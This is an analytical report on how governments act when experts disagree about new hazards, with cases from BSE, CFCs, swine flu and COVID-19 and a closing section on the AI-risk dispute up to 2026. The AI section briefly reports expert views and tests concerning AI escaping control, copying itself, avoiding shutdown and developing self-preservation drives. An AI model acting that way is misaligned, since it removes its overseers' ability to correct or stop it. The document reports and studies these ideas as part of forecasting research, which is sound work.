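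How the experts thought did matter. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels, "hedgehogs" for those who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes" for those who draw on many sources, remember their mistakes and change their minds more readily. Although simple statistical rules still beat the experts, foxes had better calibration than hedgehogs, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often things happened. Foxes were also better at discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not.

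This agrees with the table on credentials, confidence and willingness to revise. It does not show that scientific expertise is useless, because Tetlock's experts were predicting politics, where there is no equivalent of timing a chemical reaction in a laboratory. The experts surveyed in Britain in April 2020 judged the death rate from COVID-19 far better than the public did. Statistical rules also have to be built from past cases, which a new hazard lacks.

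### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts before relying on them. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

1. Analysts ask each expert two sets of questions. One set covers what the government wants to know. The other is a test, made up of questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts do not.
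2. For each question the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer.
3. The analysts work out how often a well-calibrated expert would do as badly on the test by bad luck. That probability is the expert's accuracy score.
4. They multiply it by a score for how narrow the ranges are, because a range of "between zero and a billion" is safe but useless. The product determines how much weight the expert's other answers get. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get none.

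Suppose that an expert answers ten test questions and the 90% ranges catch only four of the answers. A well-calibrated expert should miss about one. The chance of missing six or more is the sum of the chances of missing exactly six, seven, eight, nine or ten:

P(6 or more misses) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 10 ≈ 0.00015

That is about once in 7,000 times. Smaller numbers of misses are easier to excuse.

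| Misses in ten questions | Chance that a well-calibrated expert does this badly |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 or more | 7% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% |
| 6 or more | 0.015% |

(The full score also checks whether about half of the answers fall below the expert's middle estimates.)

Giving narrow ranges cannot make up for such an expert's low accuracy score. Within a panel, scores for narrowness usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by factors of thousands. A colleague who scores 0.5 for accuracy still gets about 1,100 times the expert's weight, even if the expert scores three times as high for narrowness.

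*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects the results of 49 studies with 530 experts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200, with or without weighting.

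About three quarters of the 530 experts scored so badly on their tests that a well-calibrated expert would score that low less than 5% of the time. But some experts are better than others at judging how much they know, and luck alone doesn't explain the difference. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel a thousand times. If the differences were all luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was above the median of the shuffled results, which would happen by chance about twice in ten million tries.

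Weighting experts by their test results helps, though by less than these figures indicate. When the researchers used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result, the weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its accuracy score was slightly lower. For single best guesses, averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted combination's and 1.46 times as large as those from combining everyone's full ranges equally. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them equally, which any government can do without a test.

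Cooke is defending a method he invented, and others have challenged it. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he answered an evaluation by Bolger and Rowe by pointing to the public data on experts' performance. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that researchers can rarely check the method on questions outside the test, and more performance data cannot close that gap.

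### Why new hazards supply few test questions

A good test question has to be close to the real one and have a known answer. Colson and Cooke's ideal subject for expert judgement is something like a new substance's toxicity in people, which nobody can ethically measure but which resembles things that scientists have measured, such as its toxicity in animals. They think the method is unsuitable for fields with no relevant measurements.

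New hazards often fall between these two situations. In 1988 an analyst could have tested vets on how common scrapie was in British flocks. A vet who gave excellent ranges might still have been wrong about whether BSE could infect people, because that depended on something no one had observed. Forecasting tournaments on AI have the same problem, since the questions that resolve soon may not test the judgement that matters. Testing works better for volcanologists, because a long eruption keeps producing new facts to test them on. Officials on Montserrat used Cooke's method during an eruption that went on for years.

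Small probabilities make it even harder to tell from outcomes which experts were right. If an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, it would take 29 independent cases of the same kind, all uneventful, before that figure looked too high by the usual 5% standard (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and a new hazard provides only one.

Even a large collection of old forecasts can mislead. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that forecasts of events with no fixed date, such as natural catastrophes, are hard to score fairly because some of the events have not happened yet. Suppose volcanologists estimate when each of 100 volcanoes will next erupt, and ten years later someone scores them on the 12 that have erupted. Those 12 are the early ones, so the volcanologists will seem to have expected eruptions too late, even if their estimates for all 100 were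 sound.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's review for the European Environment Agency is the largest attempt to count mistaken precautions. They searched books, articles and websites for alleged cases of overregulation, interviewed experts, and compared each case with the latest findings from international panels, national agencies or published research.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
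|---|---|---|
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Three Mile Island |
| Precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Hansen and Tickner's numbers do not establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. Of the 64 cases they classed as real, false or uncertain, four were false. False alarms therefore make up 6% of the cases if every uncertain risk proves real, and 56% if none does. They also did not count misses in the same way, so they could not compare the two.

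The rule that a government must have acted also reduces the number of cases counted. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but the claim does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, made a similar complaint in an article on Cambridge Network's website. It also objected to the "still uncertain" verdict on genetically modified crops, which it thought reflected the views of activists.

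Cox (2007) raised a more technical objection in *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the review. Cox welcomed the idea of counting but argued that the criteria labelled many risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, regulators often assume the worst case on purpose, and the review treated some of those assumptions as measurements, so it could count a risk as real even if the risk did not exist.

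Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check. Their best defence is that many of the accusations were wrong. The list includes asbestos in schools and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, and the review cites leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on real dangers.

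They also looked for features that the four false alarms shared and found few. They thought it was virtually impossible to know at the time that the risks from swine flu and saccharin were not real. That fits saccharin well, but given the evidence available in 1976, it is too generous to the swine flu programme, which continued after the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an epidemic.

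### How much ten cases can prove

The checkable mechanism pointed to the experts who were right in six of the seven disputes. A worthless signal, right half the time by chance, would do at least that well in one trial out of 16. Among nine such signals, the chance that at least one would do so is about 44%. Judged by the seven disputes alone, the true success rate of a checkable mechanism could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. A checkable mechanism should work as a signal because an outsider can verify part of it, and that is a stronger reason to prefer it than its record in these disputes.

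The finding that the majority view was a poor guide is even less secure, because a coin toss would do as badly about 23% of the time. The way people choose cases also makes the majority look worse than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that experts divide on 1,000 questions and the majority is right on 950 of them. If 1% of the disputes the majority got right become famous, and 20% of those it got wrong do, a historian will find about ten famous cases of each kind. The majority will look no better than a coin toss, although it was right 95% of the time. On a question that has never made the news, an outsider who knows only that most specialists agree should still usually believe them.

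## How governments acted while experts disagreed

Even a minister who interprets every signal well has only a probability, and must decide how to act on it. Governments in the disputes described so far responded in four ways.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wait for proof | Most European governments on CFCs before 1987; Britain in February 2020 |
| Reassure the public | British ministers on beef; the WHO on airborne COVID-19 |
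| Act in full at once | The 1976 swine flu vaccinations; the evacuation on Guadeloupe; computer repairs before 2000 |
| Take a limited or staged step | Pennsylvania's advice to pregnant women in 1979; the American ban on CFC spray cans; the Montreal Protocol, with its scheduled reviews |

Reassuring the public has the worst record. It committed officials to a factual claim, so any later precaution looked like an admission that they had been wrong. Limited steps look best in hindsight, though partly because officials were lucky, as at Three Mile Island.

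### How likely a disaster has to be

The basic rule for such choices is to act when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss the precaution would avoid, and C is the precaution's cost, including side effects. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold C/L, above which p is high enough to justify acting. For a $4 billion programme, the threshold is 4% if it would prevent $100 billion of damage and 8% if it would prevent only half that.

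Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, describes the American version of this rule in *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Agencies may regulate only if the benefits justify the costs, unless the law says otherwise. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where officials can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. He found that the hardest problems came up quite rarely. Expert disagreement over a new hazard is one of these problems, because experts give officials several probabilities and officials have no agreed way to combine them.

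Suppose sceptics put the chance of the $100 billion disaster at 0.1% and an alarmed camp puts it at 10%. The simple average is 5.05%, which is above the 4% threshold, so the government should act.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The square root of 999 × 9 is about 95, so the combined odds are about 1 to 95, a probability of about 1.04%, and the government should not act. Both calculations use the same evidence, cost and damage, so the difference in policy comes only from the choice of method.

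Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that the methods for combining two forecasts always give results on the same side of 50%. Anyone who checks only whether the combined forecast was on the right side of 50% will therefore see no difference between the methods, but precautions against catastrophes usually have thresholds far below that.

### Which average to use

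Tammet and colleagues also work out when each method gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when one source is right, nobody knows which, and each source is weighted by its chance of being right. The geometric mean is correct when both sources repeat the same evidence. It is also correct when both have overstated independent evidence in a particular way, for example by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

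If the two camps have independent evidence and report it accurately, the right combined estimate depends on the probability they started with. If both started at 1%, the sceptics' evidence cut the odds about tenfold and the alarmed camp's raised them elevenfold, so the two nearly cancel, leaving about 1.1%. If both started at 0.1%, the sceptics' evidence left their estimate unchanged, so the right combined estimate is the alarmed camp's 10%.

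*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the simple average, partly on the grounds that an unreliable source can't move it very far but can move the geometric mean by any amount. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would fall only from 5.05% to 5.00%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.04% to 0.03%. A commenter replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is then 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. A single alarmist can therefore distort the average, much as a single overconfident sceptic can distort the geometric mean.

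The geometric mean has some serious support. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a proof that, when experts start from a common prior, averaging cannot match the result of Bayesian updating except in trivial cases. Studies that Tammet and colleagues cite also found that combined forecasts in tournaments scored better when made by averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean, and then moving the result further from 50%.

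The case for averaging is still stronger in most disputes over new hazards. Tournament forecasters mostly read the same news and weigh it differently. The camps that argued over whether BSE was just scrapie in cattle disagreed about which account of the world was true, which is close to the situation where averaging is correct.

The weights don't have to be equal. In the example, the combined probability reaches 4% when the alarmed camp gets a weight of 39%. A minister can therefore ask whether that camp has at least a 39% chance of being right, and the signals compared earlier can help answer that. A lone crank who put the probability at 10% would get a weight far below 39%.

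### When waiting is worth its price

Governments can also wait for better evidence, but waiting makes sense only if the evidence will arrive before the harm becomes irreversible and at least one possible result would change the decision.

Suppose the two camps are equally likely to be right, and a year of research would show which one is. Starting the full programme now is worth $5.05 billion − $4 billion = $1.05 billion on average. If the government waits, it can skip the programme if the sceptics prove right. If the alarmed camp proves right, the programme is worth $10 billion − $4 billion = $6 billion, so waiting is worth $3 billion on average. But a late programme prevents less if some of the damage becomes unavoidable during the year.

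A third option is to spend $1 billion now on a first step that keeps it possible to prevent all the damage, and to spend the other $3 billion only if the alarmed experts prove right.

| Share of the avoidable damage that a year's delay makes unavoidable | Wait | Act in full now | First step, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $2.5 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.5 billion |
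| 39% | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 60% | $0 | $1.05 billion | $2.5 billion |

The first step is the best option once a delay would lose more than 10% of the benefit. This generously assumes that a cheap step can hold off the damage and that the government will keep its promise to decide after a year.

In 1976 officials could have stored the swine flu vaccine and watched whether the forecast pandemic appeared during the Southern Hemisphere's winter, so waiting would have given them useful evidence in time to act. The CFC manufacturers' plan to wait for a measured loss of ozone would have produced evidence too late, because the gases stay in the air for decades. In March 2020 COVID-19 infections were growing so fast that there was time for only a few studies at most. Even research that arrives in time can be useless for the decision, as better ozone forecasts were for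 the American ban on CFC spray cans.

Waiting for a particular result is different from waiting for experts to agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on when AI might match people at most kinds of thinking, warns that experts will probably keep disagreeing until such AI arrives or clearly fails to. Experts have argued over nuclear winter for more than 40 years.

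### The precautionary principle

Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle. Sweden's Corona Commission (2022), which reviewed the country's response to COVID-19, describes the principle as a duty to act against a threat without waiting for better data, and to adjust later. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

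Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. Taken literally, a rule against running any serious unproven risk would have forbidden President Ford to vaccinate the country, because the vaccine might have side effects, and also forbidden him not to, because there might be a pandemic. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually considering only one of the dangers.

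This defeats the strong versions but barely weakens the Rio version, which asks for cost-effective measures and so already requires officials to weigh the harm a precaution may do. Read that way, the principle adds to the basic rule only that an official who can't say what p is may not treat it as zero. British ministers came close to treating it as zero when they turned "most unlikely" into "safe".

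The Swedish commission illustrates the principle with the fire service, which sends enough engines for a fairly large fire and calls some back if they aren't needed. This is the reverse of a staged measure, which starts small and tightens. The better order depends on how fast the harm grows compared with how fast a government can react. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten their limits over several years because chlorine built up slowly. If an epidemic doubles every three days, a government that tightens its rules every two weeks will fall behind, so it should start with strict measures and relax them later.

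### Two statements in October 2020

By the autumn of 2020, Covid-19 cases were rising again across much of Europe, and no vaccine had yet succeeded in a large trial. On October 4, professors Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed a statement in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, after a meeting hosted by a libertarian think tank, according to PolitiFact. The *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) argued that lockdowns were doing devastating damage, including fewer childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings, worse outcomes for heart disease and worse mental health. It said that the working class and the young bore most of the burden.

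The Great Barrington Declaration noted that COVID-19 was more than a thousand times as dangerous to the old and infirm as to the young, and proposed "Focused Protection". People at low risk would return to normal life at once and build immunity by catching the virus. Schools, universities and restaurants would open. Care homes would rely on staff who were already immune and test everyone else often, and retired people would have their groceries delivered. Eventually enough people would be immune for infections to stop rising, which would make the vulnerable safer.

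Later that month 31 scientists answered in *The Lancet* with *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020). They included Marc Lipsitch, who had replied to Ioannidis in March, and Rochelle Walensky, who became director of the CDC three months later. Their statement became known as the John Snow Memorandum, after the doctor who had a London water pump disabled during a cholera outbreak in 1854.

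The John Snow Memorandum called the herd immunity approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". It said that nobody knew how long immunity lasted, that young people could suffer long illnesses, and that uncontrolled spread would overwhelm hospitals. It accepted that lockdowns had harmed health and the economy, but argued for short-term restrictions to bring infections down to a level that testing and contact tracing could handle, as Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand had done.

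| Question | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does infection give lasting immunity? | Enough to reach herd immunity | No evidence that it does | Yes |
| Can a country shield the vulnerable while the virus spreads? | Yes | No, they may be 30% of the population | Yes |
| Is it worth holding out for a vaccine? | Herd immunity does not depend on one | Yes, vaccines should arrive within months | Partly |
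| Who should bear the burden? | Not the young and the poor | Not the vulnerable, through long isolation | No |

Each side was partly right about immunity. People who recovered were much less likely to become severely ill if they caught the virus again, but new variants later reinfected many of them.

Shielding would have been hard. If each patient infects 2.6 others, about 62% of the population must be immune before infections start to fall. If 30% of people are shielding, that 62% has to come from the other 70%, so nearly nine in ten low-risk people would have to catch the virus. Some scientists, including at least one who co-signed the declaration, thought the threshold was lower because people differ in how easily they catch and spread a virus.

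The disagreement over vaccines ended first. The first large trial reported success on November 9, and Britain began vaccinating on December 8. Anyone who avoided the virus until the spring could then be protected by a vaccine, so a few more months of restrictions were worth far more than the declaration implied. Nobody could be sure of this in October, and the case for continuing the restrictions would have been much weaker if the trials had failed.

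*The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience*, a 2025 paper more favorable to the declaration, objects that herd immunity is a condition, not a strategy, because every policy ends in some mixture of infection and vaccination. That is true, but the two groups disagreed about what the mixture should be, and the number of deaths depended on it.

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice". Alwan and colleagues called the long isolation of large groups "practically impossible and highly unethical". Epidemiologists have special knowledge of whether such isolation is possible, but not of whether it is ethical. In *COVID-19 herd immunity in the absence of a vaccine*, Khalife and VanGennep (2021) also mixed factual and ethical claims, doubting that herd immunity was achievable and arguing that pursuing it would defeat the purpose of avoiding harm from the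 virus. No measurement can show how many months of a child's schooling are worth a year of an old person's life, and a reader who accepted every factual claim in Alwan and colleagues' memorandum could still have wanted the schools open.

By August 2023 the declaration's website listed about 937,000 signatures. Anyone could sign as a "concerned citizen", so the total does not measure expert opinion.

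### What happened in Sweden

Sweden is the closest thing to a test, although it made its main choices before the declaration. It relied mostly on voluntary advice and kept preschools and schools for younger children open. Sweden's Corona Commission judged this approach "fundamentally correct" and was not convinced that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns were necessary. Over 2020 and 2021 combined, Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe.

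The commission's findings on shielding are much worse for the declaration. The virus got into many care homes, and at times in the spring of 2020 Sweden's death rate was among the highest in Europe. The belief that Sweden could protect older people while the virus spread soon proved to be "more of a hope than a plan". The commission thought Sweden should have quarantined people returning from skiing holidays in late February and briefly closed restaurants, shopping centres and similar places in mid-March. It would have preferred short, strict measures at the start, followed by mostly voluntary ones, a combination that neither side had proposed in October 2020.

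The European comparison also makes Sweden's record look better than it was. Norway, a more similar country that acted earlier, had roughly a tenth of Sweden's COVID-19 death rate in 2020.

The Swedish authorities applied different standards of proof to the economy and the disease in the same weeks. They put speed ahead of precision in protecting the economy, and used only about half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside for special measures in 2020. But the Public Health Agency asked for evidence before it would act against the disease. The commission approved of the economic approach and blamed the agency's approach for measures that were too few and too late.

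### The argument over *In Covid's Wake*

The Princeton political scientists Macedo and Lee reopened the dispute in 2025 with *In Covid's Wake*, asking why governments ignored the pandemic plans they had made before COVID-19. According to *Reflections and Revisionism*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, they answer that a "laptop class" pushed for lockdowns on the Chinese model and stifled dissent, and that the measures were mostly ineffective and costly. The reviewer sees a tension between this answer and the book's finding that party politics strongly influenced what each American state did.

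The book's stronger argument is about dissent. According to a Cato Institute review, the book documents the harsh response to the declaration. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, called the three professors "fringe" in an email to colleagues and asked for a quick published rebuttal. They were specialists at leading universities and deserved a reply that separated their weak claims about shielding from their reasonable ones about schools. Bhattacharya, one of the three, became director of the agency in 2025.

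The critics have the stronger case on whether the restrictions worked. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy and Public Health* calls the book's review of the science "seriously flawed" and says it relies on a simple statistical analysis, which is weak evidence when the worst-hit places were often the ones that locked down. The letter estimates that the United States could have averted 300,000 deaths before vaccines were widely available. It adds that the choices that saved lives were generally milder than lockdowns, which is close to the Swedish commission's view.

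The letter also criticizes the declaration for having no concrete plans, and Science-Based Medicine says that Macedo and Lee treat the declaration's intended measures as if they had been carried out. The declaration did give examples, such as testing in care homes. But for households where grandparents live with working adults and schoolchildren, probably the hardest problem, it said only that suitable measures could be put in place.

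### One agreed view or several

Alwan and colleagues used the phrase "scientific consensus" in their title in the same month that three prominent professors publicly rejected their conclusions. Governments face a similar choice when they ask for scientific advice. They can request a single agreed view or one that also reports what the minority thinks.

When experts agree, their advice is clear and hard for a reluctant minister to ignore. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that a leading AI conference should produce such advice. It notes that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently until the UN's climate panel brought them to a consensus through sustained effort. It adds that people who disagree about fundamentals can often still agree on something useful, such as better ways to measure a risk. The experts in the 1976 swine flu dispute did not reach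 that kind of agreement.

A government that sees only a committee's agreed estimate can't tell whether to pay for research, because it doesn't know if the members disagree about anything the research could settle. Suppose two committees each report a 5% chance of the disaster in the earlier example. Everyone on the first committee believes 5%, so there is no disagreement to settle, while the second is split evenly between 0.1% and 10%. If research could settle the second committee's disagreement within a year, and the delay did no harm, waiting for the results would be worth about $2 billion more than acting at once.

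Reporting the minority view is also risky, because an industry can fund dissenting experts and journalists may then give them as much coverage as the majority. Advisers can reduce this risk by saying how many of them hold each view, and by asking dissenters to give a probability, propose a mechanism and name a result that would change their minds.

It also matters whether outsiders can trace where advice came from. In March 2020 British policy drew on the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions. According to *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*, the government's behavioural scientists did not recognise this "behavioural fatigue" as a concept, and its origin has never been clear. If officials had published the advice with names attached, those scientists could have objected before the lockdown.

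Governments can hear about scientific disagreement and still give the public clear advice. Sweden's Corona Commission said the Public Health Agency should have told people to stay two metres apart, instead of telling workplaces to keep "a suitable distance". It also said the government should have heard from more scientists, including critics, because ministers had depended almost entirely on the agency and ultimately on its director-general. The agency appointed an outside reference group on April 17, 2020, but by then it had already settled on its approach.

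## The dispute over AI risk, 2023 to December 2026

People who argue about AI risk often treat three separate claims as one: that AI will soon surpass human experts at nearly all mental work, that such AI could escape human control, and that it is likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to surpass experts within two years may still think people will keep control of it, and someone who doesn't expect this until 2060 may think it will probably kill everyone. People could also cause a catastrophe with AI that remains under human control, for example by using it to design a biological weapon.

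### Who holds which view

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The signers included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The statement gave no probability and no date, so people who disagreed widely about both could sign it.

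Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks it is effectively zero.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical position in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and object to both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as something like a separate species. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. This objection is sound, though limited, because hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company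 can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where such arguments diverge. They used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about current facts.

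LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as capable as any attacking AI, and he expects these assistants to block its attempts at persuasion the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century. This is a good argument that nobody can guarantee safety. But a 99% chance of extinction also depends on failures being likely and impossible to recover from, and LeCun denies that they are.

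### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has made the most sustained attempt to measure the split and narrow it. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament the institute ran in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and specialists, which rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

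The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It published the results in 2024 and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project. The concerned group were all specialists and spent a median of 31 hours. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer.

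| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups' final estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170, although both thought powerful AI was very likely this century. Assuming that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the concerned group gave it about a 23% chance of doing so by 2100 once developed (20/88), and the sceptics about 0.13%. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from what the groups expected to happen after powerful AI was developed. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that even a very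 advanced AI would find it difficult to kill everyone. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the split. These medians don't represent expert opinion in general, because the Institute chose people who already disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the participants who were concerned about AI risk.

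The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to shrink a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The reduction was small partly because the sceptics' estimates were hard to change. For a sceptic who started at 1%, a typical good question had a 20% chance of an answer that would raise the estimate, but only to 3.4%.

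The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Which forecasters saw AI coming

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results. Three are scores on standard tests, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

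| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios from the four results would favour the specialists by about 65 to one if the results were independent. They are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so a ratio of between two and four to one is more realistic. The results are much stronger evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether it would escape control.

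Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue. People who forecast well in the short term were about as worried about long-term risks as those who forecast badly. A layperson could therefore have learned almost nothing about which group was right on extinction by comparing their recent records.

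### What AI researchers believe

Field surveyed a different population in 2025. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

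More than three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible. Forty-two percent thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

Nearly two thirds of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain the basics better. That might help, but people who find a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so their doubts could explain their unfamiliarity. The sample was also small, and the response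 rate was 10%. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a larger panel's forecasts, collected between April 20 and May 11, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

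Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), though combining medians is only approximate. The wording also matters, because forecasting what a panel will agree on is different from forecasting the event. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error over that distinction in its earlier reporting, as readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

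One of the panel's short-term forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

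### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The timing now depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. In November 2026, METR published an unusually close study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

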